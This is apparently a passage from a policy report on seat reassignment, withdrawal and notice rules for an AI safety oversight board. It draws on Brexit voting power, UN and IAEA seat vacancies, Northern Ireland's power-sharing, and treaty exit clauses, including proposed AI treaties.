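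Brexit had similarly odd effects on voting power in the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws. Most proposals there need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Kirsch and colleagues calculated that Britain's departure would raise Poland's Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, by more than 28% and lower Malta's by more than 4%. The smallest states would lose power even though every remaining state would make up a larger share of both the membership and the population.

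Petróczy, Rogers and Kóczy (2018) found in *Brexit* that whether large or small states gain power when a member leaves depends on the number of states needed for a decision. The EU's 55% threshold meant 16 states with 28 members and means 15 with 27. When an exit lowers this number, large states gain power. Another exit would leave the number at 15, and small states would generally gain instead. Who benefits can therefore depend on how a percentage rounds, and rounding matters more on a small board.

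They also describe the Council of 1958, where France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 votes. Luxembourg had no power because every other member had an even number of votes, so its single vote could never bring the total to 12. If France had left and the threshold had fallen to nine, Luxembourg's share of the power would have risen to 13%.

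A member that gains from another's departure has a reason to encourage it. Petróczy and colleagues counted how many EU states would gain power from each possible exit after Brexit, allowing for the lost budget contributions, and treated each gain as a vote for that exit. Most countries' exits would benefit 20 or 21 of the other states, but those states would not represent enough of the population to pass a decision. Poland's exit would benefit enough states, representing enough of the population, to pass one. The researchers calculated only incentives, so the result is not evidence that any government wanted Poland to leave.

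The same test shows a weakness of pro rata sharing on the five-member board. A, B and E would all gain power from D's exit, and together they have 65 votes. They could pass a rule that D could not accept, such as a testing fee that only the larger developers could afford, and then divide D's votes among themselves. If the rules froze D's votes instead, only A and E would gain power, and they have 40 votes. If D's votes went to E, the members that gained would be B, C and E, with 55 votes. In both of those cases, the members that gained would need help from a member that would lose power if D left.

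A board of five or ten members can run this test in a spreadsheet, but it can be harder for larger bodies. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) places the general problem of changing a member's Banzhaf power by removing others in a class for which nobody knows an efficient method.

A and B would consider more than voting power. If D left, they would lose its dues and incident reports, and D might go on releasing models without following the rules. But if D's departure did the board little other harm, a seat rule that rewarded A and B for it could be enough to make them prefer that D leave.

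Even if D leaves entirely for its own reasons, its rivals' gain can damage the board's reputation. In the audit example, two large developers would impose on the industry a rule that had failed to pass while their competitor was present. Handing a departing rival's votes to the others would also strengthen Aidan Gomez's "cartel" charge. Giving the seat to an independent or to a successor from D's constituency would be easier to defend, even if the new member voted exactly as A and B wished.

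### The UK's seats in the European Parliament

The European Parliament combined several of these options when Britain left. Each country has a fixed number of members, and each member has one vote, unlike the ministers in the Council. Britain had 73 seats. The European Parliament (2020) reported that 27 of them went to other countries and 46 were put in reserve, which reduced the chamber from 751 seats to 705.

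The 27 seats went to 14 countries that had too few for their population under the EU's formula, rather than to every country pro rata. The formula gives larger countries more seats but fewer per inhabitant. *The European Council establishes the composition of the European Parliament* lists five more seats each for France and Spain, three each for Italy and the Netherlands, and two for Ireland. The EU used the vacant seats to correct an existing imbalance, which was easier than taking seats from other countries.

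According to the European Parliament's *Number of MEPs to be reduced after EU elections in 2019* (2018), the reserved seats could go to new member states or stay empty. Grosek and Sabbati (2020) add a third possibility, a future constituency covering the whole EU. No new country had joined by the 2024 election, but existing member states had obtained 15 more seats, bringing the Parliament to 720. If an AI board reserves a seat for a newcomer, its current members will probably ask for it before a newcomer joins.

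The timing also worked well. EU leaders settled the new distribution in June 2018, before anyone knew when Britain would leave. Britain was still a member when it took part in the May 2019 election, so the old distribution continued to apply, as Grosek and Sabbati explain. Voters elected the additional members at the same election, and those members took their seats after Britain left on 31 January 2020. A board can copy this by choosing the successor during the notice period and transferring the seat when the member actually leaves, rather than on a fixed date.

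A developer that leaves an AI safety board may keep selling models to the same customers, so its absence leaves a gap in the board's work. Britain's departure left no such gap in the European Parliament's work, because the British members had represented voters who would no longer live under EU law.

### Elections to the UN Human Rights Council

The UN Human Rights Council has 47 seats, divided among five regional groups, and fills a vacancy by electing a state from the same group. The United States announced on 19 June 2018 that it was leaving, citing bias against Israel. Rappler reported that Iceland was the only candidate its regional group put forward. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Elects Iceland to Human Rights Council*, Iceland won 172 votes on 13 July, with 97 needed, and took the seat until the end of 2019.

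The seat was empty for less than a month and the regional balance did not change. But Iceland could not replace the United States' work on the Council. According to UN News' *Iceland to take vacated US seat on Human Rights Council*, Iceland inherited no particular responsibilities, so it was unclear who would press issues that Washington had promoted, such as Sudan and freedom of expression. An AI board would find such a gap harder to fill. If Google left and a small developer won its seat, the board would have all its voting members but no access to Google's models or incident data.

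On 7 April 2022, the General Assembly voted to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council over the invasion of Ukraine. The vote was 93 to 24, with 58 abstentions, according to *Czech Republic scorecard* (2022) by ISHR, a Geneva human-rights organisation. Russia resigned the same day. Its replacement had to come from the Eastern European group, and the Czech Republic won the seat on 10 May with 157 votes and 23 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Electing Czech Republic as Member of Human Rights Council* (2022).

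ISHR attributes the vacancy to the suspension, while the United Nations describes the Czech Republic as replacing a member that had resigned. Founders of an AI board need to specify whether suspension alone creates a vacancy. A suspended member may expect its seat back, so electing a replacement would turn a temporary penalty into an expulsion. But if the rules allow a replacement only after a member resigns, a suspended member can block one by refusing to resign.

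Iceland and the Czech Republic each served only the rest of the departed member's term. This limits how much a badly chosen or unpopular replacement can do, and lets the former member run in a later election without having to unseat a permanent replacement.

### South Africa and Egypt at the nuclear agency

South Africa lost its place on the IAEA's board in 1977 without leaving the agency. The agency's statute reserved one African seat on the board for the country "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The outgoing board chose the holder each year and had regularly chosen South Africa.

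In September 1976 the agency's General Conference, where all members sit, asked the board to review this practice. The conference argued in *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (IAEA, 1976) that South Africa's apartheid government had no claim to represent Africa and did not cooperate with the rest of the continent on nuclear energy. The following year the board chose Egypt instead.

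In the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1978), South Africa's delegate called the decision illegal. He said that nobody had suggested another African country was more advanced, and that the board had relied on purely political arguments. The legal point was difficult because the statutory test concerned technology, while the objection to apartheid, though overwhelming, was about who could represent Africa.

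A board that reserves a seat for "the most advanced developer" could face the same conflict if that developer became unacceptable to the other members. The rule would be better if it also listed grounds for losing the seat, such as a proven breach of safety obligations. Otherwise the members would have to either keep a company they no longer trust or ignore their own rule.

Egypt's promotion created another vacancy, because Egypt already held one of the board's elected seats. The IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978) shows that Senegal won that seat with 75 of 76 valid votes. Senegal agreed to serve one year instead of the usual two so that the normal rotation could continue. This arrangement depended on Senegal's goodwill, and a rule on the length of replacement terms would have been safer.

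The agency still had to deal with South Africa after the country lost its seat. South Africa remained a member, and its delegate assured the same conference that it had no intention of building a nuclear explosive. In 1993 President de Klerk disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons. Losing the seat may not have influenced that programme, but the case shows that the member an AI board most wants to exclude may also be the one whose work it most needs to inspect.

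South Africa eventually returned. Mayhew quotes Morocco's ambassador, who told the agency in 1996 that the African group had excluded South Africa throughout apartheid and welcomed it back afterwards.

### Partners that stop paying in joint ventures

Companies that own an oilfield or mine together often agree in advance what happens if a partner stops paying its share of the costs. A typical contract gives the partner a short period to pay and suspends its vote until it does, while the other partners cover the shortfall. If the partner still doesn't pay, the contract may reduce its stake, which lawyers call dilution, or allow the others to take over the stake.

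Suppose four companies each invest $25 million in a project and later agree to invest the same again. One doesn't pay, and the other three cover its $25 million equally. Under a simple dilution formula, the company that didn't pay has contributed $25 million of $200 million, so its share falls from 25% to 12.5%. The other three rise to about 29% each. Some contracts impose a steeper reduction as a penalty, but courts in some countries will not enforce a penalty that is far out of proportion to the partners' legitimate interests.

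An AI board could use the same sequence for a member that stops paying its dues. The member would get a warning and some time to pay, then lose its vote, and only later lose part of its voting weight. But a partner in a mine owns something it can sell, and the others take over its costs as well as its share. Votes on a safety board are valuable mainly because they give members influence over competitors. Dilution would hand that influence to the members still paying, which carries the same risk as pro rata sharing. A wealthy member could propose an expensive testing programme knowing that a smaller rival could not afford its part. An AI board should therefore cap dues for smaller developers, and either freeze the votes of members that haven't paid or give those votes to an independent.

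### Brazil's departure from the League of Nations

A board can also lose a member through the way it hands out seats. In 1926 the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, planned to admit Germany and give it a permanent seat on the League's Council. Brazil, Spain and Poland wanted permanent seats too. A new permanent seat needed the Council's unanimous approval, and in March Brazil, which held a temporary seat, blocked Germany's.

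As a compromise, the League increased the number of temporary seats from six to nine and allowed some holders to serve repeatedly. This satisfied Poland. Brazil announced in June that it was leaving the League, and its withdrawal took effect after the required two years' notice. Spain also gave notice but changed its mind before its withdrawal took effect. Germany joined in September 1926 with its permanent seat.

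Brazil had lost nothing, but it left because another country was about to receive a status that Brazil thought it deserved too. A smaller developer on a rotating seat might react the same way if an AI board offered a departed founder's permanent seat to a newcomer.

Boards can sometimes add a permanent seat for one strong newcomer easily. When China joined the IAEA in 1984, the board agreed without discussion to add a reserved seat for it, according to Mayhew. China was an obvious claimant and no existing member lost its place. But Pakistan took the opportunity to demand more seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. Members had been arguing over the balance between regions since 1977, and an amendment they adopted in 1999 had still not taken effect in 2026. Boards should settle the general distribution of seats before anyone has a particular candidate to promote.

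### A council of two or three members

Most seat rules assume that the board can carry on after one member leaves, but this would be doubtful under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The draft, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposes strict limits on AI training and an Executive Council to oversee them. The Council would start with only the United States and China but could admit others. It would approve inspections, appoint the director of a technical body and set the budget. New measures would need the agreement of every Council member, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

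They argue that a small Council can change the agreement quickly as AI develops. The drawback is that neither founder can be replaced. If China left and the others froze its seat, the Council could adopt nothing new. Abolishing the seat would leave the United States deciding alone. India could take the seat, but it could not limit training in Chinese data centres. Other pressures would have to keep China in, and their strength would depend partly on whether the treaty would still affect China after it left.

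SAFA would be nearly as small if its three founders were the only voting members and a standard needed two of their three votes. If OpenAI left, Google and Anthropic would both have to agree to every standard, whether the board froze OpenAI's seat or abolished it. If an independent took the seat, any two of the three members could still pass a standard. The independent could then side with Google or Anthropic to outvote the other, so the two companies should agree on who appoints that person before either has a dispute with OpenAI.

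A larger AI board could use different rules for a boycott and a withdrawal. During a boycott, it would freeze the seat so that the member could come back. The minimum of four yes votes suggested earlier for routine decisions would let a board of seven keep working with up to three seats frozen. After a withdrawal, the same constituency would elect a successor for the rest of the term. An independent member named in advance by a body outside the industry would hold the seat until the election, or for the rest of the term if no suitable candidate came forward. In either case, the absent member's votes would not go to its competitors.

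## Does losing the seat keep members in? Evidence from Northern Ireland

A member may hesitate to leave if it expects a rival to take its seat. Northern Ireland's government offers a close test of this idea because it fills its posts under two opposite rules. Another party can usually take a ministry that one party refuses, but if a party refuses one of the two top posts, nobody else can take it and the government stops.

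Northern Ireland's government dates from the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended thirty years of conflict between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Members of the Assembly, the regional parliament at Stormont in Belfast, register as unionist, nationalist or other. The main unionist parties are the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) and the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), and the main nationalist parties are the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) and Sinn Féin. The Alliance Party belongs to neither bloc.

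### How a refused ministry passes on

The d'Hondt formula sets the order in which parties choose ministries. Section 18 of the *Northern Ireland Act 1998* gives the formula as S / (1 + M), where S is the number of seats the party held when the new Assembly first met and M is the number of ministries it already has. The party with the highest figure picks a ministry and names a minister. Its figure then falls, and the party that now has the highest figure picks next.

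The table applies the formula to the four largest parties after the 1998 election.

| Party | Seats | Figure with no ministry | With one | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUP | 28 | 28 | 14 | 9.3 | 7 |
| SDLP | 24 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| DUP | 20 | 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Sinn Féin | 18 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 4.5 |

Each of the ten highest figures, from 28 down to 8, gave a party one of the ten ministries. The UUP and the SDLP got three each, and the DUP and Sinn Féin got two each.

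If a party does not nominate anyone in time, its turn passes to the party with the next highest figure, and this continues until every post is full. When a minister resigns mid-term, other parties get the post only if the minister's own party declines to name a replacement. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Understanding the D'Hondt Method* confirms that no law obliges a party to take a ministry or stay in the government. The formula does not apply to the justice minister, whom the Assembly elects with the support of both blocs.

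### The two posts no other party can fill

The First Minister and the deputy First Minister have equal powers despite their titles, and neither can call a meeting of the executive, or cabinet, without the other. A member described them as "joined at the hip" in a 1999 Northern Ireland Assembly debate.

The Assembly originally elected the First Minister and deputy First Minister as a pair, with support from both the unionist and nationalist blocs. The St Andrews Agreement of 2006 replaced this election with nomination (McEvoy, *Written submission*, 2021). The largest unionist party and the largest nationalist party now name one minister each. If either party refuses, the law calls for further nominations from the same two parties. If one minister resigns, the other loses office too. Sinn Féin's Michelle O'Neill automatically lost hers when the DUP's Arlene Foster resigned in June 2021 (The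 Irish News, *Arlene Foster has resigned*, 2021).

Since 2022, the other ministers have been able to stay in office without a First Minister and deputy First Minister. They lose their posts if the vacancy lasts 48 weeks, or 24 weeks from the first meeting of a newly elected Assembly.

### July 1999: ten ministers for less than an hour

The British and Irish Governments' *The Way Forward* set 15 July 1999 as the day for the parties to choose ministries for the first time. The unionist parties objected to governing with Sinn Féin while the IRA, the paramilitary group linked to it, still had its weapons. The Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) stayed away. Its leader, David Trimble, said the process could still succeed "even if we have to park the process and review it", RTÉ reported.

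According to the official record of the Northern Ireland Assembly (1999), the presiding officer waited five minutes for Trimble to nominate ministers, then passed over his party, the UUP. Ian Paisley of the DUP attended but refused to nominate, "to oust Sinn Féin from office". Alliance's leader said he had arrived intending to nominate but would not do so without the UUP, and a small unionist party also refused. That left the SDLP with six ministries and Sinn Féin with four.

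All ten appointments lapsed as soon as the last was made. Less than half an hour before the sitting, the presiding officer had received a new rule from the British minister for Northern Ireland. It allowed ministers to continue only if they included at least three unionists and three nationalists, and none of the ten was a unionist. The Irish Times' *Ministers are nominated to executive* put their time in office at less than an hour. Seamus Mallon of the SDLP, the deputy First Minister-designate, resigned the same morning.

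The unionists gave five ministries to their opponents, but this is weak evidence that losing a seat does not deter anyone, because they had little reason to fear that nationalists would keep the posts. Mallon said in his resignation speech that the two governments had already promised to suspend the institutions if the executive did not include both sides. The posts also carried no powers yet. Each ministry could pass to another party, but the balance requirement meant that the unionists could bring down the whole executive by refusing theirs.

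The UUP's absence did have one drawback. The DUP wanted the Assembly to exclude Sinn Féin from office for a year, but it had only 28 of the 30 members needed to bring the motion and could not ask the absent UUP members for support.

### November 1999: the DUP takes its ministries

After a review that autumn, the UUP agreed to enter government with Sinn Féin. The parties chose ministries on 29 November. Peace Accords Matrix's *Decentralization/Federalism* records three each for the UUP and the SDLP and two each for the DUP and Sinn Féin, the split expected under the formula. The Assembly also reinstated Mallon by 71 votes to 28, according to The Irish Times' *Assembly awaits devolution of powers after ministers appointed*.

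This time the DUP took its two ministries. Its view of Sinn Féin had not changed, but refusing them would now have had a different effect. With three UUP ministers, the executive would have had enough unionists even if the DUP stayed out. One of the DUP's posts would have gone to the UUP, its main competitor for unionist votes, whose next figure was 7. Alliance, Sinn Féin and the SDLP would have been tied at 6 for the other, a tie Alliance had won in July.

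The DUP's choices in July and November are the best evidence that reassignment can keep a member in. The party refused its ministries in July, when refusing would help to stop the government, and took them about four months later, when refusing would only have benefited its rivals. But other things had also changed by November. London was about to transfer real powers, so a ministry now meant control of a department and its budget.

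Holding the seats did not make the DUP cooperate. The Independent reported that the party's two ministers, Peter Robinson and Nigel Dodds, would run their departments but would not sit down with Sinn Féin. Decades later, in the Oireachtas' *Strand 1 of the Good Friday Agreement* (2021), the sponsor of a law to reform the Assembly told Irish legislators that Northern Ireland had "power that is shared out" rather than power-sharing.

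### 2016: two parties choose opposition

In March 2016 a new law, the *Assembly and Executive Reform (Assembly Opposition) Act*, allowed parties entitled to a ministry to form an official opposition instead. After the election that May, the DUP had 38 seats, Sinn Féin 28, the UUP 16 and the SDLP 12. The formula covered seven ministries and would have given the DUP three, Sinn Féin two, and the UUP and the SDLP one each. The UUP and the SDLP turned theirs down. One went to the DUP and the other to Sinn Féin, which left the DUP with four and Sinn Féin with three.

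Both parties left even though they knew their larger rivals would gain, probably because a single ministry was worth little to them. In an executive dominated by the DUP and Sinn Féin, each would have shared the blame for decisions it could not change, while opposition gave it a chance to win voters who disliked the government.

Reassigning the ministries had not kept the two parties in, but it allowed the other parties to fill every post and keep the government running until the following January. Two of those parties still had a veto, and one of them then walked out.

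### The collapses of 2017 and 2022

Martin McGuinness, Sinn Féin's deputy First Minister, resigned in January 2017 amid public anger over the runaway costs of a renewable-heating subsidy. Sinn Féin refused to name a successor, and the law did not allow the SDLP to name one instead. The UK Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministerial Appointments and Regional Rates) Act 2017* extended the deadline for filling the posts after that March's election from 14 days to 108. The parties still did not reach an agreement, and the executive did not return until January 2020.

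The DUP did the same two years later. Its First Minister, Paul Givan, resigned in February 2022 in protest at the Northern Ireland Protocol, the Brexit arrangement that introduced checks on goods arriving from Great Britain. After the May election the DUP refused to nominate a deputy First Minister. It also blocked the election of a speaker, which needed the support of both blocs, so the Assembly could not pass laws either. The executive returned in February 2024.

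In both cases the veto over the top posts protected the party from the ordinary rule on ministries. If Sinn Féin had withdrawn only its departmental ministers in 2017, other parties could have taken their places. It vacated the joint office instead, so no rival could govern without it. Both parties returned under agreements that met some of their demands, on the Irish language in 2020 and on trade in 2024.

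### How much the seat rule explains

Parties' behaviour fits the theory about non-transferable posts better than the theory about transferable ones. The two long walkouts of recent years both involved posts that nobody else could fill. Where rivals could take the posts, the DUP stayed in 1999, but two parties left in 2016. These cases are too few to show that reassignment deters parties from leaving, and there are other explanations for what they did.

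One is that the parties that can veto the executive are also the largest in their blocs, so a government without them would have been weak under any rule. Sinn Féin held 27 of the 39 nationalist seats after the March 2017 election, and the DUP held 25 of the 37 unionist seats after May 2022. Under the 1998 rule, either could have voted down any candidates for the joint office. This counts against the view of a columnist, quoted in FactCheckNI's *Did the 2006 St Andrews Agreement effectively give the DUP and Sinn*, who blamed the 2006 change for giving the two parties their veto. The Assembly was also suspended from 2002 to 2007, before nomination replaced election. agendaNi's *Local parties back end to mandatory powersharing* puts its total time out of action at about 11 of its first 26 years.

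Electoral competition also matters. In 2022 the DUP was losing voters to a harder-line unionist party, and staying in government under the Protocol would have exposed it to further losses. The Institute for Government's *Northern Ireland's "government in name only" is failing to deliver* observes that the dominant parties do not seem to suffer for poor results. If voters tolerate or reward a walkout, a party may gain more at the next election than it loses by giving up office.

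The British and Irish governments also affected the outcomes by setting the timetable in 1999, organising the review that followed and brokering the later returns. The British government also made collapse easier to bear, because civil servants and the UK Parliament kept public services running while the parties held out.

These explanations weaken the case that reassignment deters exit, but reassignment also lets the remaining parties fill empty posts, whatever the reasons for the departures. They could do so at once in 2016, but not in 2017 or 2022.

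### Proposals to end the veto

By the end of 2026, three parties had proposed ways to stop a single party from blocking the executive. Alliance published its plan in May (Gould, 2026, *Alliance Party launches plans to reform Northern Ireland's political institutions*). In June, Sinn Féin proposed that the largest unionist and nationalist parties keep the right to nominate, but that the right pass to other parties if either declined (reproduced in Slugger O'Toole, 2026, *Sinn Fein now say they want to liberate the Assembly*). Emerson (2026) calls this "opt-out powersharing" in *Sinn Féin's plans for Stormont reform are historic. Naturally they're being ignored*. The SDLP made a similar proposal in November (4ni, 2026, *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate*).

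Sinn Féin had changed its position. In November 2022 it said that reform "equates to shifting the goalposts". Emerson (2023), in *Could a citizens assembly nudge Sinn Féin towards Stormont reform*, thought the party feared that others would use reform to exclude it. It has not given up the veto since. In August 2026 The Irish Times (2026) noted speculation that Sinn Féin was about to leave the executive.

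Voters seem to favour changing the rule that the executive ends if the First Minister or deputy First Minister resigns. *Public opinion on the Northern Ireland Assembly and Executive* (McCaffrey and Graham, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 2,034 people, in which 53.4% wanted the right to nominate to pass to another party and only 15.6% wanted the executive to end. The 53.4% included 33.6% who would give the nomination to the next party in the same bloc and 19.8% who would give it to the next largest party, regardless of bloc.

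The UK House of Commons Northern Ireland Affairs Committee recommended a different method. Its report, *The effectiveness of the institutions of the Belfast/Good Friday Agreement* (2023), found that the present safeguards had left the institutions "unstable and prone to collapse". According to McCaffrey's *Assembly & Executive reform* (2025), the committee proposed letting any party compete for the two posts and having the Assembly fill them by a two-thirds majority.

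McEvoy asks whether one bloc might then reach two-thirds without the other. Neither could in the Assembly elected in 2022, where two-thirds was 60 of the 90 seats. Even with the votes of all 18 members who belonged to neither bloc, the 37 unionists would have had 55 and the 35 nationalists 53. But Sinn Féin, the SDLP, Alliance, the UUP and one left-wing member together had 62, enough to choose both ministers without the DUP. These margins are small, and another election could remove them.

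### The case for keeping it

Supporters of the veto can point to its original purpose, which was to stop either community from governing without the other's consent. The Northern Ireland Affairs Committee acknowledges that the safeguards have done this. If the UUP had named the deputy First Minister in 2022, the post would have gone to a unionist whose party had only nine of the 37 unionist seats, and many unionists might have seen the result as government without them.

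Focus groups held that summer showed the same difficulty. According to McCaffrey and Graham, nationalists and people from neither bloc often said that one party should not be able to stop the institutions from working, but it was unclear whether they had considered what governing without the DUP would mean. Many unionists already felt that the system worked against them.

The way a change comes about also matters. In *Reform of Stormont*, the political scientists Kelly, Renwick and Whysall examined a transfer of nomination rights among other options. The Irish Times reported their warning against reforms that weaken the 1998 settlement (*Reforms that undermine Belfast Agreement will be 'dangerous', experts warn*, 2025). In an earlier paper cited by McCaffrey, Whysall thought temporary changes might be justified after another collapse but doubted that London could legitimately impose permanent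 ones alone.

DUP leader Gavin Robinson responded to Sinn Féin's plan by calling for "reform of the heart". Morning Star's *Sinn Fein propose Stormont power sharing shake* quotes him as saying that structures do not matter if someone approaches them in the wrong way. The DUP's conduct in 1999 partly supports him, since the seat rule got its ministers to join the government but not to attend meetings.

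### Guaranteed seats on an AI board

An AI safety board could reproduce Northern Ireland's problem by giving one member a post that the board cannot work without. Suppose developers and governments each appoint a co-chair, and the board can meet only if both agree. If the developers withdraw their co-chair, the board cannot meet and no other member can vote. The board could avoid this by letting the remaining co-chair act alone after a short period, such as 30 days, or by having a deputy take over.

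Requirements for balance can have the same effect. A rule that every decision needs at least two developers and two governments would resemble the one that ended the July 1999 executive. So few companies build the most advanced models that two or three of them could together stop the board. The board could limit such a rule to decisions that would fail without those companies' cooperation, such as a joint pause in training.

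A replacement may also refuse the seat. Alliance turned down a ministry in July 1999 because it did not want to endorse an executive without the UUP. If Google left SAFA and the seat passed to Meta, which has opposed joint oversight, Meta might well decline. The rules should therefore specify who gets the seat if the first replacement refuses it.

Even if the threat of reassignment persuades a laboratory to stay, the laboratory may hold its seat only to keep it from a competitor, as the DUP's ministers did. A guaranteed seat should come with duties the board can check, such as submitting models for testing and reporting incidents, and a member that neglects them should lose its vote.

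The deterrent is likely to be weaker for AI companies than for political parties. A ministry controls a budget and public services, while a seat on a safety board mainly gives influence over rules. A party's supporters also remain subject to the executive's decisions after the party leaves, as the UUP's supporters did in 2016 under DUP and Sinn Féin ministers. A laboratory that escaped SAFA's standards by leaving would lose its say only over rules for other companies. If it still had to meet the standards, its position would be closer to the UUP's, and its rivals' control of the seat would matter more.

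Northern Ireland's parties also get another chance at ministries after every election, when the formula is applied to the new results. A party that gives up a ministry therefore loses a few years in office at most. A company whose seat passed permanently to a rival would lose more, which might make it slower to leave but would also give it less reason to come back.

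## Setting the terms for leaving and coming back

Rules about an empty seat take effect only after a member has left. In the months before that, a board's exit clause determines whether the member may leave, how much notice it must give, and whether it can vote until it leaves. The clause should also state what the member owes after leaving and how it can return.

Treaties are the best source of models because states have long negotiated withdrawal clauses. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies default rules for treaties that lack them. Helfer (2012) notes in *Terminating Treaties* that the Convention applies only to agreements between states. It would cover an organisation of governments such as WAICO, but a board of companies would depend on its own charter and the law of the country where it was registered.

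### When the founding text has no exit clause

Under Article 54 of the Convention, a state may leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars a party from leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A party leaving under either exception must give at least 12 months' notice.

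The exception for a treaty's "nature" is vague because the lawyers who prepared the Convention disagreed. According to Helfer, Gerald Fitzmaurice presumed that states could not leave a treaty that had no exit clause, apart from a few kinds such as alliances and trade agreements. Humphrey Waldock preferred to sort treaties by type, and would have let states leave agreements on technical cooperation but not disarmament treaties. An AI safety treaty could belong to both groups, because a joint testing programme resembles technical cooperation and a cap on the size of training runs resembles disarmament.

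North Korea tested Article 56 in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant concluded that parties had no right to leave. The UN Secretary-General took the view that every other party would have to consent, and Denmark refused. North Korea seems to have given in, since it sent the committee an overdue report in 2000.

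Article 62 also allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that an AI treaty might meet this test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But drafters can easily foresee this, so the argument could fail on the first condition. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, add that legal scholars disagree about whether the article is valid and applicable in practice.

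If a board's members are companies, national law may determine whether they can leave. German law, for instance, gives every member of an association a right to leave and limits the notice period to two years, so a charter that banned exit would be partly void there.

Many treaties between states still have no exit clause. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a random sample of 142 treaties. According to Helfer, 60% had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Finke would also leave the clause out of an AI treaty if no country outside the treaty could build frontier AI. An explicit ban on withdrawal would be better, because omitting the clause would bring back the uncertainty of Article 56.

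### Reasons, and North Korea's disputed exit

Most treaties let a state leave without giving a reason. Arms control treaties are the main exception. Many let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests", and require it to say what those events are. The state usually judges for itself whether the condition is met. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and Russia could not block the exit by disagreeing.

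The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has a clause of this kind in Article X, which requires three months' notice. (Finke's appendix incorrectly gives six.) North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that the old notice had only one day left to run. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

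Many other parties to the treaty did not accept that North Korea had left. At a treaty meeting that spring, the chairman held on to the country's nameplate so that the meeting did not have to decide whether North Korea was still a party. The United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty, which implies that the treaty still applies to it. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council then imposed sanctions, but these did not stop the programme either.

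Better drafting could have prevented the argument about the missing day, though it would not have stopped the weapons programme. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect, but has no rule for pausing one. An AI board should let a member cancel its notice, and any later notice should restart the full notice period.

A board should also ask a departing developer for its reasons, because it may be leaving over a safety problem that the other members need to know about. But the exit should be valid whether or not the other members accept those reasons. Otherwise they could spend months arguing over whether the developer still belonged to the board while it released untested models.

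### How long notice usually lasts

The most common notice periods in treaties are 12 and 6 months, according to Helfer. The Vienna Convention's default of 12 months has also influenced courts. When a state withdrew its consent to let individuals sue it, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights held that the state had to give one year's notice, although the rules did not mention notice.

Some treaties also bar members from leaving in the early years. Huikuri (2023) contrasts the International Monetary Fund, which members can leave at any time, with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which no member could leave for the first three years. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the three-year bar and a further year's notice kept it a member until November 2020. A similar bar on leaving an AI board would last through several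 generations of models, and few developers would accept it.

Two recent proposals for AI treaties differ on how much notice a member must give before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months, while the draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12.

### Finke's four months

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Some countries outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI, though they are well behind. The members have no technical way to shut down each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

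Finke then imagines the case where a member would most want to leave. An outsider obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the limit by the time the outsider can use the data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned time for a much larger, one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. He therefore chooses four months.

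Four months is short compared with the notice periods in other treaties. Finke puts it at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so roughly seven in ten had longer ones. The 86 are probably the agreements with an exit clause, since 60% of the 142 in the sample, or about 85, had one. Most of the sample consists of treaties between two countries, on subjects from trade to human rights. States have therefore accepted notice this short, but that is not evidence that four months suits AI.

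The calculation has a narrower purpose than the usual notice period. It shows how long a member can safely wait while an outsider is catching up, but not how much time the other members need to protect themselves from the member that leaves. Even for its own purpose, four months is enough only if the members notice the construction on the day it begins. If they discover it two months late, the outsider can start training two months before they can. Finke acknowledges that construction may get faster and that good monitoring of computing power would change the calculation.

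The rest of his package makes withdrawal less necessary. The agreement would end after five years unless the members accepted conditions for relaxing the limit or extended it by two years. A member that disliked the limit could therefore wait for the end date instead of leaving.

### Twelve months and no chips

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last indefinitely, and they treat superintelligence as a threat to everyone wherever it is built. They would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require inspections of every group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

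A state could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During the 12-month notice period, it would have to help inspectors certify that it could no longer train or deploy dangerous AI. It would hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face what the draft calls protective actions. These would normally begin with sanctions but could extend to cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes.

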